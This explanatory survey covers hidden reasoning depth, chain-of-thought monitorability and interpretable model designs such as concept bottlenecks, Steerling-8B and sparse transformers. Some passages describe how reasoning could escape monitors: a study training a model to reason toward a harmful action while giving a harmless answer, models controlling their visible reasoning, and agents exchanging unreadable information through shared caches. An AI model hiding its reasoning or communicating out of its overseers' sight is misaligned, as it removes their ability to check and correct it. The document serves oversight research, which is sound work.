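Opaque serial depth limits what a network could do between written tokens, but it doesn't show what the network does. Even a shallow model can do easy tasks without writing any useful reasoning. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 in one forward pass.

A shallow network can also take shortcuts by working in parallel. In the example with the boxes, the first layer could work out, for every box at once, where a player would be two boxes later. The second layer could combine these results to jump four boxes ahead, and the third could jump eight. If the model followed the numbers one at a time, three layers would cover only three boxes. A problem that takes a person many steps may therefore need far fewer layers than it seems to.

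Some problems probably have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result on planning when the outcomes of actions are partly random. If a widely believed conjecture is true, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the size of this planning problem can't solve it in general. This is encouraging for anyone worried about hidden plans, but the result concerns the hardest cases as the problem grows, so it doesn't establish how much planning a network with a depth of 10,000 can do in practice.

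The result also depends heavily on which points count as readable. If the written tokens in a 1,000-token trace counted as unreadable, the bound would be about 1,000 times higher. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can use the text at a point to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or checking whether training pushed that text to resemble human writing. They acknowledge that both require judgement. Redwood Research uses a more permissive rule. A token counts as readable if it got its meaning from training on human material and developers haven't since changed the model to use it as a different kind of data. Under this rule, a trace still counts as readable even if further training has turned it into gibberish. Redwood Research chose this rule so that a company can calculate the depth before it trains a model, but it means a low figure doesn't guarantee that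 anyone can understand the trace.

Even with the same readable points, different rules for building the circuit give different numbers. Redwood Research estimates the depth of a standard transformer as

L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ N⌉ + 17)

The mixture-of-experts model above has 28 layers, hidden states of 2,048 values and a text length of 512 tokens, so this formula gives 28 × (44 + 9 + 17) = 1,960. That is less than half the 4,096 from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program. Only figures from the same method are worth comparing. Redwood Research also attributes its high figure for the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in the definition, because the figure comes from a long series of very small calculations.

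### The case for reasoning without words

Writing out every step is slow, and each token carries little information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 151,936 conveys at most about 17 bits (log₂ 151,936). A hidden state of 2,048 values at 16 bits each can hold 32,768 bits, although a network won't use all of them. A model that passes on its hidden state can therefore keep details that it would otherwise lose or need many tokens to write out.

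*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) reports that CODI, a model that reasons in continuous thoughts, matched written chain of thought on GSM8K with less than a third as many tokens. GSM8K contains only grade-school word problems, and the result doesn't show that the same reduction would hold for the long reasoning traces of today's leading models.

Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth models, save resources in another way, by running the same layers several times before producing a token. A model that runs 60 layers twice is as deep as one with 120 separate layers but stores only half as many. Repeating the whole stack k times multiplies the model's opaque serial depth by k.

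Looping a model's layers a few times weakens the argument for written reasoning but doesn't defeat it. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher and writer, notes that reusing layers doesn't in itself suppress visible reasoning. It adds computation before the next token, as a larger model would. Redwood Research agrees that a looped model isn't necessarily deeper than an ordinary one, but points out that loops make it easy to go much deeper. No open model that reasons in written text exceeds 17,000 on Redwood Research's measure of depth. Open models have gained little depth in recent years, so doubling it with loops would equal years of ordinary growth.

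Limiting the number of loops per token may not limit the whole chain, because some looped models save memory by sharing cache space between loops. A transformer caches intermediate results from earlier tokens so that later tokens can attend to them, and a looped model without sharing needs separate cache space for each loop. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but has space for only five, so that loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 stored. In loop 1 of the next token, the model then reads results it computed in loop 6 of the previous token.

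Information has moved from a later stage of the computation to an earlier one without passing through a written word. Each new token can extend the chain by five loops. After 1,000 tokens, the longest chain could be about 5,000 loops, although no token used more than ten. The model would still have to write tokens to get this extra depth, but those tokens could be filler. In an ordinary transformer, filler can't extend the chain in this way.

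### Reading continuous thoughts

Longer hidden chains would matter less if people could read hidden states directly, and researchers have made some progress towards this with probes. Ramjee trained a small model to reason in continuous thoughts and, in some cases, to reason towards a harmful action while giving a harmless answer. A probe could tell these cases from ordinary ones with 89.4% accuracy at the first hidden step, but only 58.3% by the sixth. Guessing would give 50%.

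So a monitor that checks only the end of the reasoning could miss something detectable at the beginning. But the probe gives only a yes-or-no result for one behaviour, and it needs labelled examples of that behaviour. Someone reading a written plan can notice a problem that nobody had thought to test for. Ramjee also used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and deliberately trained the harmful reasoning into it. Larger models that develop such reasoning on their own may represent it differently. Another approach is to design the network so that its hidden states are readable.

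### The dispute over Astra

Latent reasoning became a public controversy in early September 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that an anonymous source told The Information that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, Astra. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the recurrence to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

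If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning on long problems. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't quantify the comparison. They would also need to know whether the figure describes the computation for one token or for a whole response, since these could differ greatly in a model with a shared cache.

Several experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, adds that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

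OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't attribute this to the architecture. A few days later, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought was "progressively diminishing", and gave reasons other than architecture. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at controlling their own reasoning. Better pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, has made them much smarter even when they don't write out any reasoning.

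The last of these reasons shows a limit of any depth measure. Two models with the same architecture have the same bound, but the better-trained one may do much more reasoning in each forward pass. Better training can therefore make written reasoning less necessary without changing the depth.

### What developers could disclose

Outsiders can't check claims like Pachocki's without some information about the architecture. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies regularly report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes. The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. An outside body would verify the figures, but it might not need to see the architecture. Interviews with employees, and a way for them to report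 false statements, might be enough. To make the figures meaningful, companies could give them as multiples of an open model's depth, calculated by the same method.

Redwood Research also wants companies to share their evidence on how architecture affects monitoring, and to let outside experts review it and run their own experiments. Each company would publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would reassure it, and how it weighs performance against monitoring. Alongside depth or instead of it, companies could report how much a new design improves a model's abilities without written reasoning, compared with its abilities overall. This test could detect gains from better training that a depth figure misses.

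Leading developers had already endorsed a weaker norm through their industry body. The Frontier Model Forum's January brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), recommends that developers, all else equal, prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial tasks, at least until other methods of interpreting models give similar insight. It also recommends publishing evaluations of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. The brief sets no limit on depth, doesn't recommend that companies disclose their architectures, and allows other considerations to override its recommendations. A company could therefore adopt a looped design for its performance and still claim to follow the brief, and outsiders would have little basis for disputing the claim.

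Depth reports would help with that, but they would miss some hidden communication between models. Redwood Research warns that AI agents sharing parts of their caches could exchange information that people can't read while adding very little to the system's overall depth.

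## Can the computation itself be built from readable parts?

Limiting a network's serial depth restricts how much it can compute between written words, but doesn't make that computation easier to read. Some researchers therefore build networks from parts that people can understand, so that an explanation can come directly from the computation.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made an influential case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that a simpler explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. A judge or doctor who relies on the explanation usually can't tell which cases those are. Rudin also disputed the belief that readable models must be less accurate. Her evidence came mainly from tables of meaningful variables,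 such as a defendant's age and number of past offences, so it doesn't settle the question for language.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that networks with equal performance can work differently inside, so even an accurate explanation describes only the network that one training run produced. They propose choosing the variables for explanations before training and making every network use them.

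*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, April 2026), a survey, sorts readable designs into five families. Functional transparency uses operations whose effect is easy to state, such as summing a separate function of each input. Concept alignment ties internal variables to human concepts. Representational decomposability splits the hidden state into parts that people can edit separately, such as one vector for each sense of a word. Explicit modularization sends each input to specialised modules. Latent sparsity induction trains an otherwise ordinary network to use few of its connections or units. All five have drawbacks, such as being less flexible, needing more labelled data or being harder to train, and researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale.

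### Concept bottlenecks

Koh and colleagues introduced the main design for concept alignment in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). It divides a network into two functions:

c = φ(Q) and A = ψ(c)

The function φ turns the question into scores for a list of named concepts, and ψ predicts the answer from those scores alone. In the original version, ψ is a weighted sum.

In the essay grader, a neural network φ could read the essay and give each of the four rubric items a score between 0 and 1. The grade would then be ψ(c) = 3c₁ + 2c₂ + 2c₃ + c₄. If a teacher raises the second score from 0 to 1, the grade has to rise by 2, because ψ computes the grade from the scores alone.

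Training this grader requires essays with correct marks for each item and a correct overall grade. A concept loss penalises differences between φ(Q) and the correct marks, and a prediction loss penalises differences between ψ(φ(Q)) and the correct grade. Without the concept loss, the four numbers need not correspond to the items. Even with it, they may carry information beyond what their labels describe, which researchers call leakage.

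The guarantee resembles that of a program run by an interpreter. The answer follows from the concepts, but φ is still an ordinary neural network. A bottleneck also loses any information that its concepts leave out. If the best essays are witty and the rubric has no item for wit, the grader can't reward wit. Hybrid designs add a side channel of unlabelled variables to recover the lost accuracy, but the answer can then bypass the named concepts. A general language model probably needs such a channel, since no list of concepts covers everything that people write about.

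### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, applies the hybrid design at a much larger scale than earlier work. Madsen and colleagues built it at Guide Labs, which released it in February 2026. It is a diffusion model, so it fills in a block of 64 blank positions starting with its most confident predictions, rather than writing strictly from left to right.

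No existing list of concepts was broad enough to label general text, so the company created one with an automated system called Atlas:

1. A language model read 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents and tagged each with its topics, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. Software grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that didn't hold together.
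3. A language model named the remaining clusters and merged near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 concepts, and all but about 130 describe content. Most of the others describe tone.
4. A smaller model learned to assign the concepts, then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text.

The concept layer sits between the transformer and the output layer. In an ordinary model, the output layer takes the final hidden state h and gives each possible token y a score, h · W_y, where W_y is a learned vector for that token. A higher score makes the token more likely. Steerling first splits the hidden state into three parts:

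h = Σᵢ aᵢKᵢ + u + ε

Here aᵢ is the activation of named concept i, between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is that concept's learned vector. The second part, u, is a similar sum over about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, the score splits in the same way:

score(y) = Σᵢ aᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + u · W_y + ε · W_y

If the concept "academic and commercial publishing" has an activation of 0.8, and the dot product of its vector with the vector for "journal" is 2.5, the concept adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 to the score for "journal". Setting its activation to zero lowers that score by exactly 2, as long as the other parts stay the same. In the later stages of training, Guide Labs limited each position to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts, which keeps the list of contributions short.

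The split would be exact for any set of concepts, however meaningless, because the residual ε is defined as h minus the other two parts. When the model keeps the residual, the three parts add up to h, and the output layer receives the same input as it would without the split. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that if the residual accounted for most of the output, the split would be exact but would explain little in practice.

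They use training to prevent this. The Atlas labels show that a concept appears somewhere in a passage but not at which word, so the concept loss combines the activations aₜ at the positions the model has to fill in:

P(concept appears) = 1 − Πₜ(1 − aₜ)

Activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6, which the loss compares with the label. A second loss trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss, and a third discourages the two sets from overlapping. Training also removes parts of the residual at random, so that the model can't depend on it.

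### How much the residual carries

Madsen and colleagues measure the concept layer's share of a prediction by comparing the absolute sizes of the three contributions:

share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

The average share rose from 85.1% after the main training run to 87.6% after a second stage and 89.3% after the model learned to follow instructions, so the residual's share fell from about 15% to 11%. However, the named and unnamed concepts overlapped more after the last stage than before it.

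These percentages include the unnamed concepts, so the share that a person can read from labels must be smaller than 89%. Contributions can also cancel out. If the named concepts add 3 to a score, the unnamed ones subtract 3, and the residual adds 1, the concept layer's share is 6/7, or 86%, even though the final score of 1 equals the residual's contribution.

A more direct test is to remove the residual. Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues compared smaller models, they found that leaving out the residual reduced performance enough for them to keep it. Both findings can be true, since removing a channel from a finished model is different from training without it, and several benchmarks don't cover everything the model does. The findings do suggest that the named and unnamed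 concepts together still miss something useful.

### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces explanations that meet five conditions:

- **Nativeness:** the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- **Agreement:** the explanation predicts the effect of an edit. If Δ is the actual change in a score and Δ̂ the predicted change, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where ξ is a chosen tolerance.
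- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for the kinds of edit that the explanation relies on.
- **Interpretation:** each label accurately describes what its variable encodes.
- **Coverage:** the variables account for at least a chosen share ζ of the prediction, and the developer reports the residual.

The first three conditions concern whether the explanation gets the causes right, and the last two concern whether it means anything to a person. For edits at the concept layer, Steerling's arithmetic guarantees nativeness and agreement, with ξ = 0. The other three conditions depend on how well training worked, so they need evidence. For example, people in a small study rated the Atlas labels at least as highly as human-written ones. Since developers choose ξ and ζ, a claim that a model is inherently interpretable means little unless they state both values.

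Guide Labs wanted users to be able to steer its model by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states inside the transformer. After the main training run, roughly a third of concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them, because training had not included such edits. After brief additional training on these edits, the average score for how clearly the target concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and the score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06, both on a scale from 0 to 2. Naming the concept in the prompt instead, which the researchers tested before the additional training, scored 0.91 for concept clarity and 1.59 for text quality, so steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting but produced worse text.

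Even an exact edit can have unwanted effects. When the researchers subtracted the publishing concept's contribution from the output scores, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because their vectors pointed away from the concept's. The released method lowers only the token scores that the concept had raised.

### What happens below the concept layer

The exact split covers only the last, linear step. It shows how much the publishing concept added to the score for "journal", but not how the transformer's layers produced an activation of 0.8. Those layers are as opaque as in any other model, and the longest hidden chain of computation is about as long as it would be without the concept layer. Steering works inside these layers, so its full effect can't be predicted from the arithmetic of the final step.

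Madsen and colleagues describe inherent interpretability as a guarantee for particular kinds of explanation, not as a claim about every neuron or attention head. Guide Labs presents one feature as tracing an output to its training data. The model retrieves training passages that resemble the output in the model's internal representation, but Madsen and colleagues don't claim that those passages caused the output.

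Atlas concepts mostly describe what a passage is about, so they can help show whether a model drew on a topic it should have ignored, but they are much less useful for checking a calculation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. A concept layer at the end of such a network might show that a concept like "arithmetic" contributed to the answer 95, but it wouldn't reveal either path.

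### The cost of the concept layer

To measure the overhead of the concept layer, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power. They tested both diffusion models and models that write from left to right. They conclude that the overhead is small and stays constant with scale.

The evidence for this is encouraging but hard to interpret. A model's loss, or prediction error, falls roughly as a power of the computing power used to train it. Adding concepts changed the exponent from −0.060 to −0.070 for left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. These exponents would suggest that models with concepts improve faster as they grow, but Madsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the concept library, which has the same size in every model. The concept layer therefore takes up about 89% of the parameters in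 a 10-million-parameter model, which handicaps the smallest models and makes the later improvement look steeper. This distortion also makes it hard to estimate from these curves how much adding concepts worsens large models' performance. The best fit to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72.

The concept layer accounts for 4% of Steerling's parameters. With the same library of concepts, its share would fall below 1% in the largest models, because the layer grows in proportion to the network's width while the transformer grows with the square of the width. But the company hopes to expand the library to millions of concepts, which would raise the share again.

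The table compares Steerling's average benchmark scores with those of open models of similar size, before and after training to follow instructions. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

| Model | Base model, seven benchmarks | Instruction-tuned, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
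| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling's base model as within about 10% of its peers on average. Its score is about 11% below the other six base models' average of 57.8. After instruction tuning, the gap widens to about 26%.

It isn't clear how much of either gap comes from the concepts. The main training run hid too much of the text from the model towards the end, which lowered its scores on general knowledge, and the training data contained little mathematics or code. The second stage repaired some of this damage. Comparing Steerling with a model of the same size, trained in the same way on the same data but without a concept layer, would separate these causes. The other models in the table differ from Steerling in all these respects, and all of them are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

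### Making attention readable

Other designs make a different part of the network readable. The Prototype Transformer changes how information moves between positions in the text. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, replaced attention with 32 channels in each layer. Each channel has a learned vector, called a prototype, that determines which tokens write to it and which read from it. If wⱼₖ is the share of token j that goes into channel k and vⱼ is the information the token carries, the channel's content at position i is a weighted average over earlier tokens:

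mₖ = Σⱼ βₖ^(i−j) wⱼₖvⱼ / Σⱼ βₖ^(i−j) wⱼₖ

The number βₖ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly earlier tokens fade from the channel. At 0.9, a token's weight halves about every 6.6 tokens. Channels with fast decay tend to handle punctuation and common words. Because each channel averages everything in it, unrelated meanings would blur together, which encourages each channel to specialise without anyone supplying concept labels.

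To find out whether the channels had specialised, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the text that most strongly activated each prototype and asked it to identify themes. It rated how clearly the main theme stood apart on a scale from 1 to 10, giving the prototypes 6.5 and attention heads in a comparable LLaMA-style model 5.0. Features extracted from that model with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network used to find distinct patterns in hidden states, scored at most 5.9. Each prototype still had almost four unrelated themes on average, so a one-word label would often mislead. Yordanov and colleagues warn against treating the labels as ground truth.

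Edits give better evidence because they don't depend on a judge's opinion. Disrupting a prototype that appeared to stand for "female" lowered the probability of the word "women" in suitable sentences by 3.1% on average and by up to 16.6%. Disrupting a "male" prototype raised the probability by up to 17%, and disrupting an unrelated one had almost no effect. In tests on several concepts, the edits hardly changed how well the model predicted other text.

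The largest Prototype Transformer had a perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for the LLaMA-style model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. In smaller versions, the gap was much wider on longer texts, probably because everything had to fit through the same few channels. A judge model preferred the Prototype Transformer's writing to the LLaMA-style model's, however. These models are tiny and were trained on only about 250 million tokens. The Prototype Transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, are also the same opaque kind as in an ordinary transformer.

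### Making the effect of each input word exact

B-cos models show how much each input token contributed to the output, without naming any internal concepts. For a given input x, many neural networks behave like a single linear function:

f(x) = W(x)x + b(x)

The weights W(x) could serve as an explanation because they assign a contribution to each part of the input. But b(x), which comes from constants added inside the network, doesn't belong to any part of the input. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) removes those constants, so the tokens' contributions add up exactly to the output.

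They also make each layer respond mainly to inputs that closely match its weights. If ŵ is a layer's weight vector, scaled to length 1, the ordinary product ŵ · x becomes

(ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With B = 1.5, a cosine of 0.9 leaves 95% of the response and a cosine of 0.3 leaves 55%. This scaling reduces the contribution of irrelevant words and makes the explanation easier to read.

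The team converted BERT, an older model for classifying text. Accuracy fell by about 1% on news topics and hate speech, and by 4.2 points on film reviews. Hiding the words that an explanation ranked highest reduced the converted model's confidence by an average of 14.6 points more than the same test did on ordinary BERT with the best after-the-fact explanation method.

At higher values of B, the model bases its decision on fewer words and may pick up prejudices in the data. Of the test posts containing the word "black", 49% were labeled toxic. Ordinary BERT classed 53% of them as toxic, while the B-cos models classed 57% as toxic at B = 1.5 and 74% at B = 2.5. The explanations would help someone notice such a prejudice, since they show how much weight the word received.

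The exact sum doesn't explain why a word received that weight, because W(x) depends on the whole input and is computed through all the network's layers. The experiments also covered only text classifiers. The same method might show how much a model's answer drew on the question and how much on its written reasoning, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Making the connections sparse

The most detailed explanations come from networks with very few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron was connected to only a few others (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

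The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the network depended on it.

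The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of nested lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so the researchers predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure nobody had seen before is much stronger evidence that an explanation is faithful than fitting known results.

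*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reports that a large fraction of the individual weights in weight-sparse transformers have their own explanations, which isn't true of dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, partly because current hardware handles scattered connections badly. Gao and colleagues had not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable, and they think such networks are unlikely ever to match the leading models. Explaining each circuit in detail also took a researcher about a day. Gao and colleagues suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their hidden states. Editing the sparse model's signal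 for the type of quotation mark changed the dense model's choice of mark as expected, but a similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

### Are ordinary networks already readable?

Much of this work starts from the view that individual neurons in ordinary networks respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activity. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and some results suggest that ordinary networks are at least partly readable.

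In Yordanov and colleagues' theme ratings, ordinary attention heads scored 5.0, below the prototypes but well above the null-model baseline of 3.2. Dense models also made the bracket mistake that Gao and colleagues predicted from a sparse circuit, so they may handle nested lists in a similarly simple way. Both results come from small models, and neither shows how many individual neurons a person could understand.

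If most neurons in ordinary networks turned out to be understandable, there would be less reason to make large sacrifices for readable units. But the problem that weight-sparse models address would remain, because a neuron with one clear function may still receive signals from thousands of others, so that nobody can follow how the network combines them. The 16-fold difference in circuit size concerns those connections, and labelling the neurons wouldn't reduce it.

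Ordinary training also doesn't let developers choose which concepts the neurons represent, and further training may change those concepts. If a developer wants doctors to be able to edit an item on a diagnostic checklist, the network must have a variable for that item and use it in its decision. A concept bottleneck includes that variable by design, while in an ordinary network someone first has to find one and show that the decision depends on it.

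## Do concepts and steps mean what their labels say?

Even if a network has a variable for each checklist item and uses these variables in its decision, a variable may not represent the item it is named after. Madsen and colleagues therefore distinguish causal from semantic faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if it correctly reports how a variable affects the output. Semantic faithfulness requires that the variable's label describe what it encodes and that the labelled variables account for enough of the prediction.

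For example, a variable labelled "sports" may also carry information about gender. Setting it to zero changes the output exactly as the explanation predicts, but the label doesn't tell readers that gender contributed. Written reasoning has a similar weakness, since a model could use words to mean something other than what readers understand by them. Researchers have measured leakage, the extra information a labelled variable carries, in some detail in concept bottlenecks.

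### Extra information in a score

Most concept bottlenecks use soft scores, which are probabilities such as 0.92 rather than a yes or no. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the concepts should be useless. But the network that scores the concepts may score fur slightly higher for cats and tail slightly higher for dogs, and the part that predicts the answer can learn to tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores. The numbers below are made up to show the effect.

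| Photo | Fur | Tail | Fur minus tail | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 | Cat |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.92 | −0.02 | Dog |
| Same dog, after a user sets fur to 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | +0.08 | Cat |

In the last row, the user has given the system a true fact about the dog, and a right answer has become wrong.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that this happens even when developers train the two parts separately, so that the first part isn't rewarded for passing on hints. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained one network only to score the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". The correct label for both concepts was therefore always no. A second network used the two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, although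 the true labels would have allowed only 50%. A soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it preserves something about the image's shape.

Joint training made the problem much worse when a relevant concept was missing. In another experiment, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent conditions held, but the model had labels for only two of them. When those two disagree, the third determines the answer, so a model given only the two true labels could reach an AUROC of 0.875 at best. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its scores for the two labeled conditions also contained information about the third.

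Accurate concept scores don't rule out leakage, and *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that it is hard to detect from a model's performance. The remedy it proposes is to train one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's scores. If the second predicts the answer better, the scores must contain something extra. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a similar criterion for a single concept. If Cᵢ is the true label and Ĉᵢ the model's version of it, there is task leakage when

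I(Ĉᵢ; A) > I(Cᵢ; A)

With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the true label for fur provides 0 bits of information about the answer, while the fur score in the table provides 1 bit.

### Rounding the scores

The simplest remedy is a hard bottleneck, which rounds each score to yes or no before the model makes its prediction. Havasi and colleagues compared hard and soft bottlenecks on photographs of 200 bird species, described by 112 concepts such as wing colour. The "concept weight" sets how much concept accuracy counts relative to species accuracy in joint training.

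| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, concept weight 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, concept weight 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, concept weight 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, with linked concepts | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The third model named the species about as well as any other model, though it almost never got all 112 concepts right. Most of its individual concepts may still have been correct, because a single error counts as a failure. Replacing the predicted concepts with true ones is a more informative test. The hard models improved, but the jointly trained soft models got worse, as did the classifier that mistook the corrected dog for a cat.

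The last model in the table predicts each concept using the ones it has already predicted, so it can learn, for example, that fur and scales don't occur together. This recovered most of the accuracy lost to rounding.

Linking the concepts can't supply a concept that is missing from the list. For that, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no variables, which the model learns for itself. They also proposed a score for how much the named concepts c leave out:

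completeness = I(A; c) / I(A; c, Q)

The score equals 1 when the question gives no further information about the answer once the concepts are known, which is the completeness condition for a reasoning trace. In the task with three conditions, the two labelled conditions determine the answer half the time and leave it at even odds otherwise. They therefore provide half of the one bit needed to determine the answer, and the score is 0.5.

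The side channel brought hard models up to the accuracy of soft ones when concepts were missing, and correcting the named concepts still worked. Users can switch the channel off, and a small network then estimates its values from the named concepts alone. However, by the researchers' approximate timings, the full design took about 19 times as long to train as a soft bottleneck on hospital records, and between five and six times as long on the bird data.

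Hard concepts may still leak information, although Havasi and colleagues hold that they don't. Eight yes-or-no answers have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code, whatever the questions are supposed to be about. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless hard concepts captured more about the digit images than one would expect, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns of leakage through irrelevant concepts.

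*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats rounding as an ad hoc fix for a more general problem. Models are usually trained so that each variable contains the information about its concept, but nothing in the training keeps other information out. Some newer designs replace each score with a vector to gain accuracy, which tends to increase leakage because a vector has more room for other information.

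### Keeping the concepts out of the side channel

A side channel of unlabelled variables creates the opposite risk. The named concepts may be accurate, but the model may hardly use them because it gets the same information from the side channel. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this in CB-LLM, a text generator built on Llama 3 8B. They used adversarial training, in which a simple classifier tries to read the concepts from the unlabelled variables and the model learns to make the classifier's guesses uninformative.

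The researchers tested whether each named variable could detect its concept in a text and whether increasing the variable's value made the model write about that concept. The concepts were the categories in four datasets.

| Dataset | Categories | Detection, with adversarial training | Detection, without | Steering, with | Steering, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 96% | 97% | 82% | 57% |
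| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 2 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 69% |
| AG News | 4 | 94% | 94% | 85% | 52% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 99% | 99% | 76% | 21% |

Without adversarial training, the DBpedia concepts were almost perfectly accurate but had little control over the text, which checking accuracy alone would not have revealed.

Adversarial training also lowered the quality of the generated text. Perplexity, measured with Llama 3 8B, rose by 2% to 7% on three datasets but nearly doubled on the film reviews, from 59 to 116. Sun and colleagues consider such differences minor because badly broken text can reach about 500. The classifier is also linear, so it could miss concept information encoded nonlinearly in the unlabelled variables.

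Sun and colleagues tested a label directly in the version of CB-LLM that classifies text. They removed the concept "overpriced" from a model that rates reviews, and 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model found that 79% of these clearly implied that something was overpriced, which supports the label for most of them. In the other 21%, either the separate model missed the complaint or the variable labeled "overpriced" responded to something else.

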